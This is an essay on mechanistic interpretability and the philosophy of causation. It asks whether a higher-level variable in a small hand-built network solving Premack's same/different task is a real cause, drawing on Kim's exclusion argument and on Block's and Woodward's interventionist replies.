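# Are the algorithms found in neural networks real causes? Causal exclusion, higher-level causation and causal emergence

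## The question, and a small network to test it on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple arithmetic units. Engineers seldom write that arithmetic by hand. A training procedure adjusts it over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so engineers can end up with a working program without knowing much about how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how these networks produce their outputs. Its results often take the form of an algorithm. For example, a network might first compute whether two items are the same, store the result in its middle layers, and then use it to produce an answer. Researchers test such a claim by finding where the result seems to be stored, overwriting it, and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

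Claims of this kind are causal. "The network gave this answer because the first two items were the same" cites sameness as a cause, but sameness is not one of the numbers in the program, and those numbers completely determine the output on their own. So one can ask whether the abstract variable causes anything, or whether it is only a convenient way for people to talk about numbers that do all the causing. Philosophers of mind have long asked this about pains and beliefs, which seem to move our bodies although neurons alone appear to be enough to move them.

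### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

The units of a network are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. After the first layer, each unit computes its activation by multiplying every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding the products, and applying a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. A micro-level description of the network gives the activations of its individual units and the weights between them.

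That description leaves out nothing that affects the output, yet people who have it still ask for an explanation. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". Anyone can go through a model's operations one at a time, but doing so does not answer the questions that made people want an explanation, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* argues that one could in principle write a whole language model as a single composite function, but that this function alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The paper uses the term "re-description fallacy" for trying to settle a dispute about a model's inner workings by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices or only predicts the next word.

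Both arguments concern explanation, though, and a defender of the micro level can accept both. People need short descriptions because they cannot follow billions of multiplications, but a short description may not name a cause. A falling barometer indicates that a storm is coming but does not cause it. Philosophers call something epiphenomenal when it is present but causes nothing. The worry is that abstract variables in networks are epiphenomenal, so that they reliably indicate what the network will do without helping to cause it.

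The barometer also shows why interpretability researchers do more than read information out of a network. In probing, an older method, they train a separate small classifier to predict some feature of the input from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry information about the feature, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

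### Causal models and interventions

Causal models make precise the idea of changing something to see what happens. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a function that gives its value from the values of certain other variables, its parents. A variable without parents has a constant function. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can compute every value by starting from the parentless variables and working forward. A neural network already fits this definition, because each activation is a variable whose function is a weighted sum followed by ReLU. An algorithm written as a few logical steps fits it equally well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the network as the low-level causal model and the algorithm as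 a high-level hypothesis about what the network computes.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding what normally determines it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's function with a constant. The variable's parents then no longer influence it, but everything downstream responds to the new value as usual. Feeding a network an input also counts as an intervention here, because it overrides the default values of the input variables.

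Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation, which is based on interventions. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or the probabilities of its values) while all the other variables in the system stay fixed. By this definition, the barometer doesn't cause rain, since pushing its needle down brings no rain. The definition assumes that we can change X while holding the other variables fixed, which is harmless for most purposes but not all.

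Experiments on networks rely heavily on interchange interventions, which set part of a network to the activations it would have had on a different input. (Interpretability researchers often call this activation patching.) The Stanford AI Lab's post illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in a certain hidden unit, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5 the subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9. On the input 4, 5, 6 the subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 3, 5 again, but sets that hidden unit to the activation it had on 4, 5, 6. If the unit holds the subtotal, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is some evidence for the hypothesis, and getting the predicted output on every such swap would show that the unit plays the role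 the algorithm gives to the subtotal.

This kind of edit is appealing because it only writes values into the network that the network itself produces on some input. Setting a unit to an arbitrary number can put the network in a state it never normally enters, and its behaviour there may be irrelevant to how it ordinarily works.

### A network that compares two pairs

The network is small enough to check by hand. It performs a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation, which they do only if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. This requires comparing two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees can do the task, while other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

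An obvious algorithm solves the task. It checks whether the first pair is equal and calls the result B1, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It does the same for the second pair to get B2, then checks whether B1 and B2 agree. Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand for a network of thirteen units that does the same job with sums and ReLUs. Its behaviour is easiest to follow when every input is 0 or 1.

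The four inputs are x1, x2, x3 and x4, where x1 and x2 form the first pair and x3 and x4 the second. The first hidden layer has four units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0. If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, then h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, then h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. The sum a = h1 + h2 is therefore 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not, and the sum b = h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair.

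The second hidden layer also has four units, which hold ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The first two of these add up to the distance between a and b, because one of them is always zero. The output unit adds those two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, so that the whole network comes down to one formula:

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of y = 0 means that both pairs show the same relation, and any output above 0 means that they do not. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, there are four cases.

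| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Distance between a and b | 0.99(a + b) | y | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | yes |

In the last row the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0.

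Readers who look up the example may find the last two output weights given as +0.99 instead of −0.99. The plus signs cannot be right, because two mismatched pairs would then give y = 1.98, and the network would fail on the case that makes the task hard. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) confirms the minus signs, since its formula for a larger version of the network subtracts both terms, each with a weight of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number (0.01 in the version here).

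When the inputs are only 0s and 1s, the subtraction is unnecessary, because the distance between a and b already gives 0, 1, 1, 0 in the four cases. It matters in the larger network, which compares three shapes and receives each as a pair of decimal numbers. Two mismatched pairs of shapes then usually differ by different amounts. For one such input, a is about 1.58 and b about 1.30. The distance between them, about 0.28, would wrongly signal a difference in relation, but subtracting 0.99 times their sum brings the total well below zero. The method fails if a is more than 199 times as large as b and b is not zero, because the output is then positive and the answer wrong. No input made of 0s and 1s comes near this limit, but an experimenter who wrote arbitrary numbers into the hidden units could easily pass it.

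### The variable B1

No part of the network is labelled B1, so one has to say which activations correspond to it. Geiger and colleagues match it to the first two hidden units, h1 and h2. B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | a | B1 ("the first pair is equal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

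The pattern (1, 1) would also count as "equal" by this rule, but no input produces it, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. So B1 is best understood as a variable over the three patterns that occur.

B1 is a higher-level variable (or macro variable), meaning that its value depends on the activations of multiple units, here two. The activation pattern that gives it its value on a particular occasion is its realiser. When the first pair is equal, the realiser is always (0, 0). When the pair is unequal, the realiser can be (1, 0) or (0, 1). This second case is an example of multiple realisation, in which different activation patterns give a higher-level variable the same value. In the larger network with three shapes, the first pair can be unequal in six ways (three choices of two shapes, in either order), and each produces a different pattern in the hidden units.

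B1 also supervenes on the units, which means that B1 cannot change unless something at the micro level changes. But replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes two activations and leaves B1 at 0. The replacement doesn't affect the rest of the network either, because the second hidden layer uses only the sum of h1 and h2, which is 1 in both cases.

An interchange intervention tests how well B1 describes what happens inside the network. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair is equal and the second unequal, the network computes a = 0 and b = 1 and outputs 0.01, meaning "not the same relation". If we run it again on this input but give h1 and h2 the activations they have when the first pair is (1, 0), a becomes 1, b stays 1, and the output drops to 0, meaning "same relation". The algorithm gives the same result, because changing B1 from 1 to 0 while B2 stays at 0 makes them agree. Activations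 from the pair (0, 1) also bring the output to 0. Activations from (0, 0) leave it at 0.01, as the algorithm predicts, because B1 was already 1.

The only way to set B1 to 0 is to write (1, 0) or (0, 1) into h1 and h2, and the output then follows from the units and the weights. A researcher would naturally report this as an experiment on B1, in which changing whether the first pair counts as equal changed the answer. We would expect that result if B1 were a cause, but also if h1 and h2 produced the whole effect and B1 merely changed with them.

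The network outputs 0.01 on the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The micro-level explanation is that h1 was 1, the other three units of the first hidden layer were 0, and the weights turned these values into 0.01. The higher-level explanation is that the first pair was unequal and the second equal. Both are correct. The micro-level explanation describes every step that produced the output, leaving no gaps. The higher-level one identifies what mattered, since the other kind of mismatch, (0, 1), would have produced the same 0.01 through a different unit. According to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, once the lower level supplies a sufficient cause, a distinct higher-level cause has nothing to add. Does B1 cause the output, or do only h1 and h2?

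## The exclusion argument: only the units do the causing

Kim's *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) states the exclusion argument in terms of minds and brains. The argument's target is non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything in the world is physical but mental properties, such as being in pain, are not identical with any physical properties. Defenders of this view usually appeal to multiple realisation. A person and an octopus can presumably both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common, so being in pain can't be the same thing as having one particular pattern of neural activity. The view attracted many people because it seemed to leave psychology its own subject matter. Kim argues that people who hold it cannot consistently believe that pains cause anything.

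### The argument about minds

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Mental properties are distinct from the physical properties that realise them (distinctness).
2. What happens in the body wholly determines what happens in the mind (supervenience).
3. A physical event that has a cause at some time has a physical cause at that time (closure).
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at some time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in cases of true overdetermination (exclusion).

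The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) deals with the exception separately, by adding the premise that physical effects are not systematically overdetermined.

Closure allows for non-physical things, and even for a non-physical event to cause a physical one alongside a physical cause. Exclusion rules out the extra cause but does not determine which of the two to reject, so the argument needs both principles. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as a puzzle in which closely related claims are inconsistent with the claim that mental properties ever causally explain anything. Solving it means finding a principled reason to give up one of the claims.

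Kim argues in two stages. Suppose one mental event, a pain (M), causes another, a desire for an aspirin (M\*). By supervenience, M\* has a realiser in the brain, P\*. Given P\*, M\* has to be present whatever happened beforehand, so it is unclear what M could have contributed. Kim concludes that M could have caused M\* only by causing P\*. He defends this with the general principle that to bring about a property that supervenes on others, you have to bring about one of its realisers. To relieve a headache, for example, you have to change something in the brain.

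The second stage concerns M, which has its own realiser, P. P is sufficient for P\*, because P guarantees M and we have supposed that M is sufficient for P\*. So P\* has two simultaneous sufficient causes, M and P, which are distinct by the distinctness premise. Exclusion allows only one of them. If we keep M and drop P, closure still requires a physical cause of P\* at that time, and we face the same choice again. So we must drop M, which leaves a single process in which P causes P\*. Kim compares M and M\* to successive shadows of a moving car. The later shadow reliably follows the earlier one but is not caused by it.

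Some critics resist the first stage. Campbell, in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, disputes Kim's assumption that there is a tension between M causing M\* and P\* determining it. Ned Block, a non-reductive physicalist, also sees no tension. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (2003), he treats causation as holding within a level and determination as running from a lower level to a higher one. But Block doesn't dispute that M can cause M\* only by causing P\*. The first stage is unnecessary if the effect we want to explain is physical, such as an arm moving.

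### The same steps in the network

In the earlier example, the input is (1, 0, 0, 0), so only the first pair is unequal and the answer is "no" (not the same relation). Here M is B1 = 0, its realiser P is the pattern (1, 0) in h1 and h2, M\* is the answer "no", and P\* is the output activation, y = 0.01. The weights and the second pair stay fixed throughout, since neither B1 nor its realiser determines the output without them.

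The answer is "no" whenever y is above 0, so B1 can affect the answer only by affecting y. But (1, 0) is enough to fix y at 0.01. If exclusion is true and B1 is distinct from its realiser, B1 had no effect on the answer.

Supervenience holds here by construction, because we defined B1 in terms of h1 and h2. Closure also holds by construction if we take the activations as the physical domain, because each activation after the input is a function of only the activations in the previous layer. For brains, by contrast, closure is an empirical claim. Its defenders mostly point out that physicists have explained many events without needing a mental cause, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who are unconvinced, including some who think that chemistry already contains causes that physics leaves out.

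Distinctness holds only partly. Two patterns realise B1 = 0, so B1 = 0 can't be identical with either. But only one pattern, (0, 0), realises B1 = 1, at least when the inputs are 0s and 1s, so we can say that B1 = 1 is that pattern. Arithmetic can't show that exclusion is true. Kim regards it as a general constraint on causation and does not see how anyone could successfully challenge it.

He also offers a second argument that P causes P\*, for readers who think that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If P had been absent, he reasons, M would have been absent too, and so P\* would not have occurred. This inference can fail in the larger network with three shapes. If the first pair is A and B and the second pair is equal, we can remove the first pair's realiser by replacing B with either A or C. Replacing B with A makes the pair equal and changes the answer,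 but with C the pair is still unequal, a new pattern realises B1 = 0, and the answer is still "no". The weights don't determine which replacement "would have" happened. Kim's case is therefore stronger when made in terms of sufficiency, because the arithmetic shows that P is sufficient for P\*.

### Why a variable and its realiser are not two independent causes

The obvious way to keep B1 as a cause is to say that y has two sufficient causes and that this is harmless. Many philosophers find widespread overdetermination unbelievable, and their objection is reasonable in the case of souls. If an immaterial soul and a brain were each sufficient for every movement of your body, two independent processes would have to produce the same movement every time you acted, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

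A network can contain overdetermination of that sort. Suppose two units, p and q, both hold 1 and feed an output z = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q). Then z is 1, and it stays 1 if we switch off either unit. It falls to 0 only if we switch off both. Each unit is sufficient for z to be 1, and each can be on without the other.

B1 and its realiser are not like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that Mills, a defender of overdetermination, applied to mental and physical causes. The effect should still occur if either cause occurs without the other. B1 = 0 can occur without (1, 0), because (0, 1) also realises it, and y is still 0.01. But (1, 0) can't occur without B1 = 0, because the pattern fixes the variable, so there is no second case to test. For the same reason, it is no coincidence that B1 = 0 occurs whenever (1, 0) does.

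Kim gave a further argument against overdetermination in his earlier book, *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), which Block quotes. Kim considers the world most similar to ours in which the physical cause is missing. If the mental cause were sufficient by itself, it would still produce the physical effect there, and closure would fail. Block replies that in the most similar world, something else may realise the mental cause. If Cain had eaten slightly different food for ten years, he would have been made of different molecules, but he would still have strangled Abel. The network supports Block's reply. If h1 and h2 did not hold (1, 0) but B1 stayed at 0, they would have to hold (0, 1). That pattern causes y = 0.01 by the usual arithmetic, so closure holds.

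So the coincidence and closure objections to B1 both fail. What remains is the feeling that B1 has no work left to do, which Block thinks depends on a bad metaphor. If causes are whatever causal laws connect, and there are causal laws at several levels, then two sufficient causes do not add up to more than 100 per cent of the work. Kim, however, takes a cause to be something that produces its effect, which he regards as a stronger relation than the effect's merely depending on it. On this conception he seems to have the stronger case, since no step in the network's arithmetic takes B1 as an input.

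### Whether the units survive the argument

No step in the hardware takes h1 as an input, either. On a computer, h1 = 1 is a string of bits stored as electrical states of transistors. The string may sit in different memory cells on different runs, and another machine may store it in a different format. The hardware also does not follow the network's formula exactly. A common 32-bit format cannot represent 0.99 exactly and uses a number very slightly above it, so on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) the machine gets about 0.00999999 instead of 0.01. So h1 supervenes on the hardware, and many hardware states realise the same activation. If a sufficient cause lower down excludes B1, a sufficient cause lower down should exclude h1 as well.

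Block objects that the exclusion argument would make causal powers drain away to the bottom level of physics. He finds it hard to believe that only the bottom level contains causes, and he argues that there may not even be a bottom level. Physicists have not settled whether matter divides without end, with new properties at every level. If it does, each level would lose its causal powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that, because physics has not settled whether there is a bottom level, it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death. That is not an open question, so Block concludes that something must be wrong with the exclusion principle. Even if there is a bottom level, it may be an unlikely place to find causes, since Bertrand Russell argued that advanced physics has no use for the notion of a cause.

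Some philosophers don't draw Block's conclusion, because they would rather question whether biology and geology describe real causes than give up the exclusion principle, which they find compelling. The objection still has a more modest use for claims about networks, and that use doesn't depend on anything in physics. Someone who uses the exclusion principle to deny that B1 is a cause can't then say that h1 is one, unless they explain why causal power stops draining away at the units.

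Block reports that Kim begins his reply by distinguishing two things that people call levels. Socrates is on a higher level than his cells because they are parts of him. His goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, but all three are properties of Socrates, so they are on the same level. Exclusion operates between properties of the same thing and does not move causal powers from wholes to their parts. In the network, B1 and the pattern (1, 0) are both properties of the pair of units, while h1 is a part of that pair. So the pattern competes with B1, but h1 alone does not.

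Block calls this a Pyrrhic victory. Socrates has neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, and nothing said so far prevents his mental properties from losing their causal powers to each of these in turn. Likewise, B1 = 0, the pattern (1, 0), the bits and the electrical states are all properties of the same piece of hardware.

Kim also appeals to what he calls micro-based properties, which a whole has when it consists of certain parts that have certain properties and stand in certain relations. For example, being a water molecule is having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in the right way. Micro-based properties can have causal powers that none of the parts has, but they don't compete as causes with the arrangement of the parts, because they are identical with it. The pattern (1, 0) fits this definition because it is the property of having 1 in the first unit and 0 in the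 second. The activation h1 = 1 would also escape exclusion if it is identical with some arrangement of electrical states.

### Directions in activation space

Interpretability researchers often look for variables in directions rather than in single patterns. The activations of a layer with n units are a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, and the layer's position along it is the weighted sum of the activations. The sum a = h1 + h2 is the position along the direction that gives both units a weight of 1. For inputs of 0s and 1s, a carries the same information as B1.

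It isn't obvious whether a = 1 is a micro-based property. Like the weight of a pile of stones, it belongs to the whole pair of units, and it has effects that neither unit's activation guarantees. However, more than one arrangement of the parts can produce it. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both sum to 1, and so would (0.5, 0.5) if an experimenter set the activations to those values. Block raises this difficulty in general, asking why a micro-based property could not have several decompositions, as jade does, since some jade is one mineral and some is another. Kim usually responds to such cases by splitting the property into two that share a name. That sounds reasonable for jade, but less so for rigidity. Diamond and glass have quite different structures and break in different ways, yet the same law of angular momentum applies to both as long as they stay rigid. Temperature is also realised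 differently in a gas and a solid, and few people would conclude that it causes nothing.

A direction seems to be at least as good a candidate for a cause as temperature. The next layer's weights multiply h1 and h2 by the same number, so every pattern with the same sum has the same effects from there on. This network also allows a simpler argument. The second hidden layer has a unit whose activation, a, is 1 exactly when the first pair is unequal, and anyone who accepts activations as causes has to accept that one. The higher-level variable is spread over two units in the first hidden layer, with two possible realisers, but is a single activation in the second.

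### Identifying B1 with its realisers

Kim thinks that the argument forces a choice between mental causation and the distinctness of mental properties from physical ones. Where he can, he keeps mental causation and gives up distinctness. He does this by what he calls functional reduction, which first defines a property by its causal role and then finds the states that play that role. Being in pain, for instance, might mean being in some state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and groaning. If a certain kind of neural activity plays this role in humans, then a human's pain on a given occasion is an occurrence of that activity and has all its causal powers. Kim thinks that this works for beliefs and other cognitive states but not for the felt quality of experience.

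B1 is an easy case. We can define B1 = 0 as a state that a mismatched first pair causes and that makes the answer "no" if the second pair matches and "yes" if it does not. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both meet this definition. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the occurrence of B1 = 0 is the occurrence of (1, 0), which caused the output. On this view, only the units do the causing, but B1 is still a cause, because on each occasion it is nothing more than what the units are doing.

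The problem is with the general claim. A researcher who reports that the inequality of the first pair changes the answer means to cover every mismatch, not only this one. Kim allows that pain in general is not epiphenomenal, but he considers it causally mixed because its realisers differ in what they cause, and he does not expect it to figure in scientific laws. If B1 = 0 were mixed in this way, a single causal claim about it would really be several claims about different patterns.

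But Kim himself says that two realisers must differ causally, or there is no reason to count them as two. In the small network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) do have different causes, since they come from opposite mismatches. They also respond differently to damage, because switching off h1 destroys one but not the other. However, their effects are identical from the second hidden layer onwards. If effects are what matter, Kim should count them as one realiser, which would make B1 = 0 fully unified. In the larger network, the patterns for A followed by B and for B followed by A give the same sum, but the patterns for A and C usually give a different sum, and so a slightly different y. As a group, these patterns agree only on whether y is above 0. How unified B1 is therefore depends on which effects one cares about, and researchers can measure it for a given network.

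Some philosophers keep B1 and its realiser distinct and relate them by something weaker than identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that a higher-level property has some of its realiser's causal powers and no others. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, and nobody thinks they compete. In the same way, (1, 0) can do whatever B1 = 0 can do and a few other things, such as setting off a probe that looks only at h1. This explains why B1 and its realiser don't compete. It is more doubtful whether it gives B1 any causal standing beyond what it gets from the units, and a defender of Kim would say it doesn't.

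### Lerchner on computation and observers

Kim accepts that the higher-level property exists and asks whether it causes anything. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner questions whether computation exists at all without someone to describe it. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind but does not present his findings as his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He argues against computational functionalism, the hypothesis that conscious experience arises from abstract causal organisation, whatever the physical material. According to Lerchner, physical processes are continuous, and symbols appear only when an agent that already has experiences divides those processes into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that running an algorithm could never be what makes something conscious.

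Lerchner's paper cites the exclusion principle, but the argument in its abstract doesn't depend on it or involve supervenience or competition between two sufficient causes. Like Kim, Lerchner thinks the physical vehicle drives the behaviour. He calls this "vehicle causality" and contrasts it with "content causality", which he reserves for systems whose physical constitution gives them experience. One could accept either argument and reject the other.

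The labels on B1 depend on an observer. We could have written 0 for "equal" and 1 for "unequal", and nothing in the network marks the first two inputs as a pair of objects. The division into two values is also partly our choice, since a sum of 0.9 would give an output of 0.009 where a sum of 1 gives 0.01, and we read both as "no". But the weights group (1, 0) with (0, 1), and would do so even if nobody had ever looked at the network. (Hilary Putnam raised a more general worry, that one can describe almost any physical system as running almost any program.) Lerchner may be right that meaning requires a mind, but it wouldn't follow that the grouping is only a matter of description, and a causal claim about B1 needs only the grouping.

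Critics have mostly attacked the conclusion about consciousness. *Computation Enables Action*, a response on the forum LessWrong, praises much of the paper but calls it absurd to suppose that machine consciousness is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. This doesn't answer Lerchner's argument, because he explicitly says he isn't claiming that only living things can be conscious. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution, but not because of the program it runs.

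### Accepting the conclusion

One can also concede that B1 causes nothing and deny that this matters. People usually object to epiphenomenalism about pains because it seems to make our knowledge of them a mystery. It seems to leave unexplained why our reports of pain go with actual pains, and how evolution could have favoured creatures that feel pain. But these things are hard to explain only if the link between the pain and the brain is a brute fact. Where we understand why the lower-level facts settle the higher-level ones, we can explain the correlation through the lower level alone. When a character in a video game seems to blow up a building, for example, the hardware does everything, and learning this doesn't make it a mystery why the building fell.

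A four-row table shows which patterns make B1 0, and anyone can follow each pattern through the weights to the output. Someone who thinks only the units do the causing can therefore use B1 to predict the network's answers, even after an experimenter overwrites h1 and h2, without ever calling B1 a cause. That makes the view hard to refute. But the barometer also allows predictions, and moving its needle doesn't change the weather, whereas setting B1 to 0 when it would have been 1 changes the network's answer on every input of 0s and 1s. If both are epiphenomenal, we still need another term to mark this difference.

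## Interventionist replies: Woodward, and List and Menzies

Interventionists would call B1 a cause, but not the barometer. On their view, if setting a variable from outside changes something else, the variable causes that change, even if lower-level variables also settle the outcome. Two arguments against Kim start from this idea. Woodward, in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), argues that a higher-level variable and its realisers can all be causes, and that we can often leave the realisers out of an explanation without losing anything. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), argue that a higher-level variable can be a cause when its realiser is not, the reverse of Kim's conclusion. Their argument needs a premise that Woodward rejects, so his could succeed even if theirs fails.

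### Woodward's criterion

On Woodward's criterion, X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes X from one value to another would change Y. The definition of a direct cause that Millière and Buckner adopt is similar, but it also requires all the other variables to stay fixed.

If the background circumstances are that the second pair matches, changing B1 from 1 to 0 raises y from 0 to 0.01, so B1 causes y. Raising h1 from 0 to 1 while h2 stays at 0 has the same result, so h1 also causes y. Under the criterion, neither claim counts against the other. Someone who thinks causation is what the criterion describes therefore has no reason to accept the exclusion principle.

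The word "some" makes the criterion easy to satisfy. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else pecks at a scarlet target. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" causes the pecking by this criterion, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, even though changing it from scarlet to crimson would not. Woodward also considers a stricter criterion, which requires every intervention that changes X from the one value to the other to change Y in the same way. "Red or not" meets this criterion, but "scarlet or not" does not. The pattern (1, 0) is like scarlet, because replacing it with (0, 0) changes the answer but replacing it with (0, 1) does not. So "(1, 0) or not" meets only the first criterion, while B1 meets both.

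Woodward thinks neither version is more correct. He mostly works with the permissive one, partly because the strict one seems to make many ordinary causal claims false. On his view, it is true that the scarlet colour caused the pecking, but this claim leaves out that other reds would have done the same. He says such a claim lacks proportionality, and that, other things being equal, we should prefer causal claims that more fully show what the effect depends on.

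We need that preference because even the strict test does not single out B1. Franklin-Hall, one of Woodward's critics, imagined a variable for the pigeon with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The counterpart for the network has only the values (1, 0) and (0, 0). Every change between them changes the answer, so this variable passes the strict test, but it leaves out (0, 1).

Franklin-Hall also objected that a preference for fuller variables leads to absurdly broad ones. If tickling the pigeon's chin also makes it peck, then "red target or tickling" covers more of the causes of pecking than "red target". The network has such a variable too. Unlike B1, a variable D that is 1 when exactly one pair is unequal determines the answer by itself. Woodward replies that an experimenter can set the colour and the tickling separately, and can block one route (with a blindfold, say) while leaving the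 other open, so they should stay separate variables. The same goes for B1 and B2. If we hold h1 and h2 at 0, the answer on (1, 0, 0, 0) changes from "no" to "yes", while the answer on (0, 0, 1, 0) stays "no", although D was 1 for both inputs. We can predict this difference from B1 and B2 but not from D.

### When the realiser makes no further difference

A higher-level variable could pass these tests and still give a poor account of what happens if the details beneath it also mattered. So Woodward adds a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. Suppose a higher-level variable and the micro-level variables both make a difference to some effect. The micro-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to that effect if, once an intervention has fixed the higher-level variable, changing them in ways consistent with its value makes no further difference.

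On inputs of 0s and 1s, the network meets this condition. With B1 fixed at 0 ("different"), swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) never changes the output, whatever the second pair is, because the two patterns have the same sum. With B1 fixed at 1, the units can hold only (0, 0), so there is nothing to vary. Multiple realisation alone would not guarantee this, because conditional irrelevance also requires all realisers of a value to have the same effect.

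A gas meets the condition almost perfectly. Describing its molecules takes six numbers each, three for position and three for momentum, and a vast number of arrangements have the same temperature. Once we fix the temperature and volume, the particular arrangement makes almost no difference to the pressure.

Whether the condition holds depends on the effect. In the larger network with three shapes, when the second pair matches, a mismatch with a sum of 1.58 gives y = 0.0158 and a mismatch with a sum of 1.30 gives y = 0.0130. So with B1 fixed, the realiser still makes a difference to y, but not to the answer, because both outputs are above 0. A researcher who reports that nothing beneath B1 matters should therefore specify the effect.

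Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the micro-level one, even if we could write the micro-level one down. A list that assigns "peck" or "no peck" to every exact shade captures the same dependence as "red", only less concisely. Similarly, for a network of thirteen units, a table that maps patterns to answers does as well as B1.

The two differ when nobody can write the table. Woodward holds that an explanation has to show what the effect depends on, and that a derivation that exists only in principle is not enough. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman remarked that he did not understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Similarly, having a language model's weights does not explain most of its answers. One could object that this makes the case for B1 depend on human limitations. Woodward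 accepts that our limitations affect which explanations we can produce. But they don't determine whether a compact variable exists that makes the details irrelevant, and some systems have no such variable.

### Patterns that the inputs never produce

The check on B1 used only the patterns that inputs of 0s and 1s produce. But the definition of conditional irrelevance covers any change consistent with the value of B1, and an experimenter can set the two units to any numbers.

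Suppose the experimenter writes (1, 1). The units are equal, so B1 is 1 by the rule that Geiger and colleagues use, but a is 2. If the second pair matches, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the answer is "no". If the second pair is unequal, with b = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 1 − 2.97, which is negative, and the answer is "yes". Those are the answers for a first pair that is different. Any pattern of two equal positive numbers has a sum above 0, so it also gives "no" when the second pair matches. Of all the patterns that count as "equal" under the rule, only (0, 0) acts as "equal".

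Interchange interventions can produce this failure if the experimenter swaps one unit at a time. On the input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first two units have activations (0, 1). Setting h1 alone to its activation on (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1), which neither input produces. Swapping both units together avoids the problem.

A better rule for B1 would also avoid the problem. The first pair could count as equal when a is 0 and as different when a is above 0. This rule agrees with the old one on every pattern the inputs produce, and it classifies (1, 1) correctly.

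However, no rule of this kind works for activations past the network's limit, where one sum is more than 199 times the other. Suppose the second pair is unequal, with b = 1, and the experimenter writes (200, 0) into the first two units. Both pairs now count as different, so the answer should be "yes". But y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no". If the second pair is equal, (200, 0) also gives "no", as a different first pair should. So (200, 0) acts as "equal" when the second pair is unequal and as "different" when the second pair is equal, and neither value of B1 fits it.

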